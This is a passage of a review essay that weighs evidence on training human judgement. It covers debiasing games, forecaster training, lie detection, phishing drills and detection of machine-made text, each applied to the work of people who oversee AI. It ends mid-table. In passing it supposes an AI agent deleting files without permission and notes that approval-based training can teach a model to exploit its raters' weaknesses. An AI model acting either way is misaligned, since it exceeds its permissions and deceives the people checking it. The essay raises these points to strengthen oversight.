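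In one of their regular courses, the same students had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a certain but significant cost. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in cold weather. One graph plotted past engine failures against temperature and looked inconclusive on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature.

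Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Some students happened to play the game before they got the case, and others did not. Sellier and colleagues dropped 26 people who might have known the case already, which left 182 trained students, who had played first, and 108 untrained ones. Among the untrained students, 72.2% made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students.

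The accepted manuscript reports that trained students were 29% less likely to race, and the Association for Psychological Science's news summary, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, repeats that figure. But the journal's abstract, under the title *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, now gives 19%. The 19% figure matches the students' choices, since (72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 is 0.19.

The groups differ by 13.4 percentage points, so for every 100 students trained, about 13 more made the right choice. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 25 points, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The game's maker advertises a 19% improvement in "real-world decision-making" on its sales page, *MISSING*, though the students were making a decision about an imaginary race in a classroom.

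Because the students chose their own sessions, those who trained early may have been better decision-makers to begin with. The trained group scored higher on a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, although the training could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score, grades and several other characteristics, and the effect remained. They also compared only students who played within a day before or after getting the case, since those students should be more alike. Among these 50 students, 85.7% of the untrained and 50% of the trained chose to race. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

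The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the students who had played at least six weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had played within the previous 11 days. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and concluded that the effect had not faded. But the long-delay group had only 57 students, and they chose to race just nine percentage points less often than untrained students, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

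Withdrawing was always the correct choice, which is a more serious problem for applying the result to overseers. The students could catch an error but could not raise a false alarm. If they had simply become more cautious, like the merely suspicious rater, their choices would have improved just as much.

Sellier and colleagues considered this explanation. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect of training remained significant, though barely, after adjusting for confidence (p = 0.047). This is some evidence against the explanation, although confidence in a decision is not quite the same as willingness to take risks.

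The students' written reasons are inconclusive. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, 1.45 on average against 2.07, but not significantly more arguments against it. They also made no more use of temperature, the key to the case. Sellier and colleagues take this as a sign that both groups read the case equally closely. It would also fit with trained students becoming warier without finding the decisive evidence. The scoring cannot distinguish between these explanations because it gave equal credit to good and bad arguments about temperature. A second case, in which the data favoured racing, would have been a better test.

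### The dispute over leaving the laboratory

Sellier and colleagues ran the racing study partly to answer two well-known critics. One was Daniel Kahneman, who formalised the idea of cognitive bias with Amos Tversky in 1972. As Sellier and colleagues present the objection, training may teach people to recognise and correct a bias when prompted, but ordinary work contains no such prompts. Laboratory gains might also come from people trying harder because they know they are being studied.

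The other critic, Hal Arkes, argued in 1991 that many biases are side effects of mental shortcuts that usually serve people well. Training people to distrust these shortcuts could therefore make their judgement worse overall. For example, a rater who learned to doubt every answer that looked right would waste a lot of time if most of those answers were right.

Research before Sirius gives the pessimists considerable support. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. In other work they cite, doctors, like untrained patients, chose different treatments depending on whether they read survival rates or the equivalent death rates. Philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent across similar moral dilemmas as other academics.

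Some evidence, mostly from much longer training, points the other way. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes research in which social science students reasoned better about statistics in their last year of college than in their first. They also improved more than students of the humanities or natural sciences. But a degree takes years, and students choose their own subjects.

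The racing study is a fairly good reply to Kahneman, because the students had no reminder of the game and did not know that anyone was measuring their bias. It answers Arkes less well. Sellier and colleagues point out that training improved the decision, but they had picked a decision in which the usual shortcut gives the wrong answer. To find out whether debiasing makes other decisions worse, researchers would also need to test decisions in which the shortcut works.

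Korteling and colleagues searched four databases and found 52 separate articles to screen. They kept those that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that measured transfer by observing behaviour in a realistic setting without telling people what the test was for. Only 12 studies qualified. All of them tested whether the effects lasted, but only the racing study tested transfer to other tasks and contexts. Eleven tested games or videos, often on the same few biases. They concluded that there is "currently insufficient evidence" that such training substantially improves people's decisions in real life.

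The twelfth study, Aczel, Bago and colleagues' *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015), gave two groups of 50 Hungarian students three hours of training without games. The students learned about biases and then practised spotting the same bias in situations that looked different. By Korteling and colleagues' account, four weeks later this practice had helped only on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring the size of a sample, and no single bias had clearly diminished. This is discouraging because the exercise was based on the idea that people need practice in recognising a problem's structure, which might also explain the petroleum students' results.

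Korteling and colleagues are less persuasive about the racing study itself. They write that the game had a transfer effect for about 19% of the students, and they call this a low number. But 19% is the relative reduction in wrong choices, not the share of students the training helped. Their measure could not have shown that training helped the 28% of students who would have made the right choice anyway, even if every student had made it after training.

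They also suggest that the students may have learned only the "trick" of looking for disconfirming evidence when faced with a hypothesis, and still favour their own beliefs as much as before. That may well be true, but the trick would still be useful to an overseer. A rater who always tries to find an input that breaks a program is doing much of what the job requires, even if the rater is still biased about politics. The harder part is remembering to do this when an answer looks fine.

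Korteling and colleagues think that many biases come from the way the brain's networks process information, or from habits that helped early humans survive, and that they will always be hard to train away. They expect better results from changing how people work, such as having a team use a checklist or hold a "premortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. A rating form that requires a written objection is the same kind of aid.

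### The biases an AI overseer faces

None of these experiments involved checking an AI system, so how closely the games match an overseer's work is a matter of judgement. Confirmation bias seems the closest match. A rater who has decided that a model's answer is right can read the rest of it looking for support, and the game's lesson to look for a case that would disprove a rule applies directly.

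Representativeness bias is probably relevant too. A rater may accept a false proof because its layout and vocabulary resemble those of a correct one. The bias also includes neglecting sample size, so a red-teamer might conclude from five harmless replies that a model is safe. The training had some of its largest and most lasting effects on this bias.

Overseers can also anchor on a model's estimate if they see it before making their own. The anchoring results are the least trustworthy of the six because the questions meant to measure the bias gave inconsistent scores. Korteling and colleagues consider these results meaningless. A developer could avoid some anchoring by asking raters for their own estimate before showing them the model's.

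The other three biases apply less directly to overseeing AI. An overseer with a bias blind spot may see no need for a second opinion. Social projection could mislead a rater who has to guess which answer most users would prefer. The fundamental attribution error concerns judgements of people, but an auditor might make a similar mistake by attributing an agent's bad behaviour to a lasting tendency in the model when an unusual prompt caused it. It is unclear whether training on human characters would help with that.

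IARPA chose these biases for intelligence work, and several that matter to overseers are missing. Authority bias is the tendency to judge an authority's opinion as more accurate regardless of its content, and an overseer may treat a capable model as an authority. A related bias, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. Other professions have trained people to counter it.

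Outcome bias, or judging a decision by how it turned out, is another. Suppose an AI agent deletes files without permission and nobody turns out to need them. A reviewer who looks only at the result would approve the agent's work, and the next deletion could do serious damage. Aczel and colleagues did include outcome bias in their course, but the course had no lasting effect on it.

Intelligence analysts face opponents who try to deceive them, but these experiments did not adapt their stories and questions to exploit players' remaining weaknesses. Training a model on human approval can teach it to exploit the weaknesses that remain in the people judging it.

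## One-hour training for forecasters in the Good Judgment Project

Some of IARPA's contractors tested debiasing games with questionnaires, while others trained people to predict real events. From 2011 to 2015 the agency ran a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events around the world. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and gave a random share of them up to an hour of training. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the project was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

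### Questions, scores and random assignment

IARPA set 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date or who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The agency wanted events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, with clear rules for deciding what had happened. Questions stayed open for three to four months on average. Volunteers chose which ones to answer and could revise a forecast until the question closed.

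The project used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome. For a yes-or-no question this doubles the usual figure, so scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Each forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it, and the score for a question was the average of the daily scores.

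*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment inside the tournament. In the first year, the project randomly assigned most volunteers to one of two kinds of training or to none. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in a team. Returning volunteers usually stayed in the same group. Everyone who answered enough questions received $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy, though leaderboards displayed the best scores.

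The volunteers were not typical of the public or of most raters. In the first two years, 83% were men and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education. Many spent several hours a week on their forecasts for very little money.

### What the hour contained

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, follow the training through all four years. At first there were two modules. One taught probabilistic reasoning, and the other taught people to imagine several possible futures and challenge their own assumptions. The project merged the two in the second year. In the third it added advice about politics and summarised the course with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, which stands for ten principles:

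- Comparison classes: find out how often similar events have happened, and start from that rate.
- Hunt for the right information.
- Adjust and update forecasts when new evidence justifies it.
- Mathematical and statistical models: use them where they exist.
- Post-mortem analysis: go back over past forecasts to learn from them.
- Select the right questions: answer those on which you have an advantage. In the fourth year this became advice on how much effort to give each question.
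- Know the power players and what they want.
- Norms and protocols: consider how institutions usually behave.
- Other perspectives: look for political views besides your own.
- Wildcards: allow for accidents and other surprises.

The failure over Iraq illustrates the first principle. By Chang and colleagues' count, about 13% of all countries and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons at the time of the 2003 invasion. Analysts who started from these rates would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had such weapons, though the rates don't show that it had none. Chang and colleagues found no discussion of a base rate in the intelligence assessments.

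Trainees also read about common biases, particularly overconfidence, and did a short calibration drill.

### The size of the gain

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone:

| Year | Untrained: score (people) | Trained: score (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario module | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
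| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, but its figure for the second year is 12%. The difference was statistically significant every year. Adjusted for the difficulty of the questions people chose, it was 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is small compared with the games' effects on questionnaires but impressive for forecasts of real events. In absolute terms it is modest, similar to the difference between always putting 54% on the outcome that later occurred, which would score about 0.42, and always putting 56% on it, which would score about 0.39.

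Many people took part in more than one of the four years, so the years are not independent experiments. Three-quarters of the second year's forecasters had also competed in the first.

The effect lasted at least one season, or about nine months. Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each year, and Moore and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit faded. Researchers followed the effects of the debiasing games for only eight to 12 weeks. Returning trainees went back into the training group each season and could reread the material at any time, so these results don't show that the effect of a single hour of training lasted four years.

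Nobody knows which part of the training mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in a forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes scored better, averaging 0.17 against 0.42 for all forecasts that cited any principle. But forecasters chose when to cite a principle, and comparison classes are easiest to use on questions with plenty of precedents, which may also be easier to answer. Forecasts that cited post-mortems had the worst scores, presumably because people hold post-mortems after a bad forecast. The four political principles showed no benefit as a group. The gains from training were also smaller in the two years that included them, although the questions and many of the volunteers had changed by then.

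The training seems to have changed people's confidence more than their choice of outcome. Moore and colleagues report the following averages over three years for people working alone:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the outcome they thought most likely | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| How often that outcome occurred | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved discrimination as well as calibration in the first two years. These results are compatible. Trained people may have become better at judging which of their forecasts deserved confidence, while still favouring the same outcome on most questions. That would help a developer decide which ratings to send to a second reviewer. It would help less with accepting or rejecting outputs, where the nearest equivalent is how often people picked the right outcome, and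 that rose by less than one percentage point. (The percentages are only a rough guide, since people chose their own questions.)

Ability and practice contributed to accuracy largely independently of each other. People who did better on tests of numeracy, reflection and spatial reasoning were more accurate in all four years, but there was no consistent sign that they gained more from training than others. Measures of persistence and open-mindedness added little. Together, Chang and colleagues' measures of training, practice, ability and motivation explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

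Chang and colleagues use "targeted practice" to mean the number of forecasts a person made per question. This number may reflect attention more than learning, because having competed in an earlier year did not significantly improve people's scores. Moore and colleagues also found that forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

### Better judgement or more frequent updating

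The scoring rewarded people for keeping forecasts up to date. Suppose two people give an event a 50% chance, and both raise it to 90% when they next check the news. One checks after 40 days and the other after 80, and the event happens on day 100. Their average scores are 0.21 and 0.40 (lower is better), even though they read the evidence in the same way. If training mostly encouraged people to check more often, it would have improved their scores without improving their judgement.

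Trained forecasters updated their forecasts more often. In the first year, those who took the probability module made about 1.6 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for untrained forecasters. In the third year, the figures were 4.3 and 1.9. However, trained forecasters answered fewer questions, so they made no more forecasts in total. In the fourth year, they reported spending about as much time on the work as the untrained group (3.7 hours a week compared with 4.1).

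Several analyses tried to separate the two explanations. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early people made their first forecast and how many forecasts they made per question, and training still had an effect in both years they studied. Chang and colleagues found that more frequent forecasts accounted for a significant part of the effect in the first and third years, but not in the second or fourth.

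Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined all four years in *Small steps to accuracy* and estimated that more frequent updates accounted for 17% of the effect of training, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 35%. Smaller updates accounted for another 29%, with a range of 9 to 55%. On average, trained people changed their forecasts by 19 percentage points per update, compared with 22 for untrained people.

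Forecasters who made smaller updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Greater effort doesn't explain the smaller updates, since these forecasters read no more news through the project's website than others did. Their first forecasts may have been better because they started from a comparison class. Telling trainees to make smaller updates would be a mistake, because accuracy got worse when Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's scores with updates shrunk by up to 30%.

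A person's first forecast on a question is a fairer test of judgement, because updating can't yet have helped. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that training improved these forecasts too, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. They also adjusted for the size of people's updates, which may have hidden some of the benefit. In year one of Mellers and colleagues' data, people working alone scored 0.40 with probability training and 0.44 without it on forecasts made in a question's first week. The gap was the same size in year two, but the first-week effect that year was not significant when solo forecasters and teams were analysed together.

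Extra updating therefore probably explains some of the gain, but less than half. No one randomly assigned people to update more or less often, so its exact share is uncertain. The distinction matters for overseers because if a course works by making people look again, a rule requiring a second look could achieve the same thing for less money.

### The people who remained, and the questions

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. Few people dropped out during a season (7% in the first year and 3% in the second). The larger problem is that Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, the project assigned an average of 177 people to each condition, but the analysis included 152 untrained people and only 119 and 113 from the two trained groups.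 Trained people attempted fewer questions that year, so the cut-off probably excluded more of them. If the excluded people were less committed, the training would look better than it was.

In their analysis of the same year, Mellers and colleagues seem to have included nearly all of the roughly 1,600 people assigned, and they still found a clear effect. So the cut-off can't explain the whole result.

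Newcomers are another check because they had not chosen to return after a year of forecasting. Trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7% in years two, three and four. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, though some groups had only about 50 people. The gaps among returning volunteers were larger, at 13% in year two and 9% in year three. In year three, the gap was larger partly because untrained returners did worse than untrained newcomers. The true effect on someone new to forecasting may therefore be nearer the bottom of the published range, although the gain was about 10% in the first year, when everyone was new.

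A later reanalysis of the first two years gives another reason for caution. It estimated each person's underlying ability from their forecasts, and its results differed from the original interpretation once it controlled for other variables. If training changed some of those variables, as it changed how often people updated their forecasts, controlling for them could have removed part of a real effect.

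The mix of questions may also have favoured the trained group, much as the racing case favoured any student who became more cautious. Of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues could classify, 77% ended with the status quo unchanged. Training that steers people towards historical rates and warns them against predicting too much change would improve scores on such questions, even if it didn't teach people to tell likely changes from unlikely ones.

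Atanasov and colleagues found that training clearly helped on questions where a deadline passed and nothing changed, but its benefit was close to zero on all the others. Only 165 people had answered enough of those other questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Training also improved discrimination, the ability to separate events that occur from those that don't. This is evidence that training did more than shift forecasters towards predicting that nothing would happen, because such a shift would not improve discrimination.

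Relying on historical rates can hurt forecasts when an unusual event occurs. One first-year question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This was more bad luck than bad judgement, but overseers looking for rare failures face a similar problem, because they need to catch the exceptions even though the usual outcome is often the safe guess.

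### Training, teams and superforecasters

After the first year, the project took the 60 best performers, five from each experimental group, and put them into five teams of 12. It called them superforecasters. The second-year scores allow a comparison of training with teamwork and selection:

| Group in year two | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
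| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and putting untrained people in teams lowered theirs by 18%. Superforecasters' scores were about half those of untrained people working alone, and about a third lower than those of trained teams.

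These comparisons combine the effects of several factors. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning, so their scores partly reflect what colleagues told them. They also received extra instruction in how to run a good discussion. The superforecasters were picked for accuracy, but they also had strong teammates and a flattering title. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Nobody tested the same 60 people working alone.

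Selection clearly explains part of the superforecasters' accuracy, though. If the top performers had merely been lucky in the first year, they should have slipped back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that this did not happen in either of two successive years. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' results in successive years was 0.65, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

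Selecting forecasters by their track record takes a long time. The project started with thousands of people, asked them at least 100 questions, waited six to nine months to learn the answers and kept the top 2%. Tests given in advance are quicker but predict accuracy less well. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which followed 743 of the volunteers for two years, links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

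The hour of training compares well with selection by such tests. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that it improved accuracy as much as an extra 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, would. To get the same improvement through selection, an employer would have to turn away most applicants. An employer can also do both, by training the people it hires.

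Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their own expertise on each question and found no strong link between those ratings and accuracy or calibration. A developer that lets raters choose tasks they feel expert in should check whether they do better on those tasks.

### Beyond geopolitics

All the questions concerned politics, economics and security, and nearly all were about the following year. Within that range, the project's researchers, as quoted by AI Impacts, found that people who were accurate about one region or type of question tended to be accurate about others. That finding is about differences between people, so it doesn't show that the training would work as well on another subject. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' political forecasts approached chance about five years ahead, so no course could help much with forecasts that far out.

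Studies of training in other subjects, such as those of the football app and the Canadian analysts' course, have had mixed results. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues randomly assigned specialists in breast and blood cancers to receive training or not. The trained group predicted the outcomes of five recently completed trials and learned how accurate their predictions were. Both groups then predicted the results of trials still in progress. Kelly and Mandel cite this study as an exception to the usual benefit of feedback. The training was much narrower than CHAMPS KNOW, and five examples may be too few to learn from.

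Forecasters in the tournament also had several advantages that overseers of AI often lack:

- The answers arrived. Forecasters received new scores whenever a question closed.
- There were records of similar cases. A new AI model has no such history, at least at first. Even a known error rate would not show which of its answers are wrong.
- Forecasters had weeks to gather independent evidence and change their minds. A rater may have a few minutes and little to go on except the output itself.
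- They could skip questions they knew nothing about.
- World events were not optimised to fool them. Governments do hide their plans, but nobody adjusted the questions to exploit the forecasters' particular mistakes.

These conditions may have mattered more than the training. Even untrained people working alone were only about four points overconfident, compared with an average of nine in the earlier studies that Moore and colleagues cite. That gap is larger than the two-point improvement from training, though the earlier studies used different people and tasks. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback was important, but they could not test this because everyone received it. They also note that if feedback were essential, calibration should have improved with experience, and it did not. So we can't tell from the tournament whether an hour's training would keep working for people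 who never learn the answers.

For some AI outputs, the correct answer becomes known later. A program that passed review may crash a month later, and a developer could trace the fault back to the reviewer and score the original judgement. For outputs that nobody can check, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, review a substitute, scoring people by how close their forecasts are to the group's consensus. In forecasting, such scores are among the better indicators of skill when outcomes are unavailable. They could mislead badly in AI oversight, because if a fluent but wrong answer persuaded most of the raters, the few who noticed the error would get the lowest scores.

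## Training people to spot lies, phishing and machine-made content

Researchers have trained people to detect lies, phishing and machine-made content. These tasks are closer to AI oversight than quizzes or forecasts are, because the material looks genuine when it isn't. Liars and fraudsters try to mislead the people judging them, and developers have made the output of image generators and chatbots very hard to tell from human work. Overseers, however, usually know that a machine produced what they are reading, and have to work out whether it is wrong.

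### Lie detection

Without training, people are poor at spotting lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 206 studies in which people judged strangers' statements correctly about 53% of the time. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Police officers and other professionals did no better than anyone else.

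Hauch and colleagues combined 30 experiments that compared trained with untrained people. The 3,614 participants were mostly students. Some courses taught signs of lying in the body or voice, some taught people to analyse what a speaker said, and some only told people whether each judgement had been right. On average, training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. Results of individual experiments ranged from clear harm to a very large benefit. The average effect was 0.37 in the 22 published experiments and 0.20 in the eight unpublished ones, so if the analysis missed other unpublished experiments with disappointing results, the overall average is a little too high.

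Eleven of the experiments reported accuracy on lies and truths separately, which helps to show whether people had learned to discriminate or become more suspicious. Trained people got better at recognising lies (an effect of 0.42) and stayed about the same at recognising truths (0.06). For a rater, this means a higher catch rate with about the same false-alarm rate, and so a higher d′.

Results varied considerably around this average, though. Training significantly improved people's ability to recognize truths in six of the 11 experiments and significantly worsened it in three. The effect depended a lot on which signs the course taught. Courses that taught signs of lying improved accuracy on lies by 0.55 and had no effect on truths, while courses that taught signs of honesty improved accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by only 0.25.

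Some of this is probably a change in how readily people call a statement a lie. In a 2009 experiment by Masip and colleagues, trainers taught people supposed signs of lying or of honesty that were in fact unrelated to either. People taught the signs of lying called more statements lies, and people taught the signs of honesty called more statements true. Hauch and colleagues could not measure such shifts across their 30 experiments, because most did not report how often people answered "lie". Training probably improved people's ability to tell lies from truths somewhat and added an unknown amount of bias.

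Courses on what the speaker said worked best, with an effect of 0.65, compared with 0.28 for courses on body language and voice. Feedback alone had an effect of 0.19, or 0.06 without one unusually successful experiment. Courses on body language and voice probably did worse than those on content because gestures and tone are only faintly related to lying. The content of true and false accounts differs a little more clearly, since true accounts tend to contain more details, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting.

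A later test of facial cues was also discouraging. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to learn to read micro-expressions (very brief facial expressions), take a bogus course or have no training. Everyone then judged five videos, and those trained on micro-expressions did no better than the others. With only five videos, the test could have missed a small benefit.

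Overseers can probably use the general lesson, which is to examine what is said and ignore how it is said. Specific signs of honesty, such as details, corrections and admissions of doubt, are less likely to help them. A person has to invent false details and remember them, but a language model can add all of these signs to a false account with almost no effort.

### Phishing drills in a hospital

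A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a 2023 randomised trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre.

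Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. The hospital randomly assigned about a fifth of the staff to a control group, who saw only an error page if they clicked. Employees in the other four groups who clicked saw a training page, which was either written advice or an interactive exercise and covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

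Across the ten emails, the average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of email made a much larger difference, with fewer than 2% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and nearly 31% on one about a change to the vacation policy. If an employer without a control group sent the vacation email before the training and the password email afterwards, the click rate would drop by about 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything, and the employer could easily credit the training.

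The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and just under 10% clicked in the first month, so the rest of the "trained" staff received the second email without having seen any of the material. Over half of the visits to the page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of all visits. The trial is therefore useful for deciding whether an employer should run such a programme, but it reveals little about what people learn when they pay attention.

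Ho and colleagues examined whether staff who finished their training were less likely to click on later emails. Among staff given the interactive exercise, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had not. Among staff given pages of advice, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Neither comparison was randomized, since people chose whether to finish, and only those who kept clicking could finish several. Ho and colleagues argue that if careful people were simply more likely to finish, completing a page of advice should also have predicted fewer clicks. That is reasonable, but an exercise takes more effort than a page, so the people who complete it may be more careful still.

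The hospital also required a yearly security course. Staff who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

Laboratory studies had been much more positive. Their volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, and 15 minutes in one case, before sorting emails they knew might be fake. A nurse checking email between patients has no such warning. Kahneman made a similar objection to laboratory work on debiasing. Raters are arguably closer to the volunteers, because looking for errors is their job and an employer can pay them to finish a course. People who audit long records of an AI agent's work may be closer to the nurse, because most of what they read is harmless. Even in the laboratory, gains on security quizzes wore off within one to five months.

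The trial has the same gap as the racing case because the hospital counted clicks on imitation attacks but not genuine emails that staff wrongly ignored. Greater suspicion could therefore account for the whole 1.7-point difference. Ho and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Lain and colleagues, who found that trained employees did no better than those who were only emailed a warning of consequences if they failed again.

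### Machine-written text

The best-known early attempt to train readers to recognise machine-written text is now out of date, because it used GPT-3, a model from 2020. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed online workers five short passages (stories, local news articles or recipes) and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Untrained readers were right 58% of the time when the machine was the older GPT-2 and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when it was GPT-3.

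Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new readers, using GPT-3 for the machine-written text. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another guessed whether a human or a machine wrote each of three practice passages, and saw the answer and an explanation after each guess. The last group did the same with pairs of passages, one human-written and one machine-written. After training, accuracy was 52% with the advice, 55% with single passages and 53% with pairs. Only training with single passages improved accuracy significantly, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

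Even that small gain reflected both a better ability to tell the texts apart and a greater readiness to call any text machine-written. On stories, readers trained with practice passages caught 53% of the machine-written texts, compared with 36% for untrained readers, and Clark and colleagues' figures imply that false alarms stayed at about 40%. On news, the catch rate rose from 37% to 45%, but false alarms rose by a similar amount. Training also made readers more confident. The share of answers marked "definitely" rose from about 50% to about 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points.

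Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, studied people who had used the technology for far longer. They hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half machine-written under the same headlines. Four freelancers never used chatbots, or never used them for writing. These four identified 57% of the articles by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. The five who often used chatbots for writing identified 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. Their d′ was about 3.2, compared with about 0.1 for the other four.

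The five then judged articles by other models. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. Russell and colleagues gave them no training and never told them which answers were right.

Nobody assigned these people to use chatbots, so experience may not fully explain their results. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader among their first five, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which makes luck unlikely, but people who edit or write for a living may have been unusually attentive to prose before chatbots existed. The contrast with Clark and colleagues is also indirect, because Russell's study used longer articles, paid better, and tested chatbots from 2024, which overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" and often wrote optimistic endings.

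A Czech experiment comes closer to showing that people can learn the task. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes showing 254 native speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. In each pair, a person wrote one passage and GPT-4o wrote the other as a continuation of the same person's text. A random half of the participants were told after each pair whether they had chosen correctly, but not what to look for. The group with feedback became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. People without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

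Participants could not have made this gain just by becoming more suspicious, because every pair contained exactly one machine-written passage. However, they practised on text from only one model in a single session, so the experiment cannot show whether the skill would last or carry over to another model.

Feedback barely helped people detect lies, but it helped these readers detect machine text within 17 pairs. Text from one model probably has consistent patterns that readers can learn, whereas liars give themselves away in different ways, if at all. A similar difference may explain why experience helps chatbot users detect machine text but doesn't help police officers detect lies. Chatbot users know the source of everything the chatbot writes, while officers question many liars and often never find out who lied.

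This makes long exposure look better than short instruction, provided that people learn the truth about what they see. Course length may also matter. In Hauch and colleagues' analysis, lie-detection courses of 5 to 20 minutes had no effect on average, while longer ones had effects of 0.39 to 0.49. However, only 14 experiments reported a length, and they differed in many other ways.

### Machine-made faces

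Very short training has worked better with faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute course on ordinary people and on super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on tests of recognising and matching faces. The course pointed out the flaws in six machine-made faces, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. Trainees then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the first six again.

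In the main test, people saw 80 photographs of real faces and 80 faces from a generator called StyleGAN3, one at a time. The false-alarm rates below are approximate, since they come from each group's average d′ and cut-off:

| Group | Machine-made faces caught | Real faces wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
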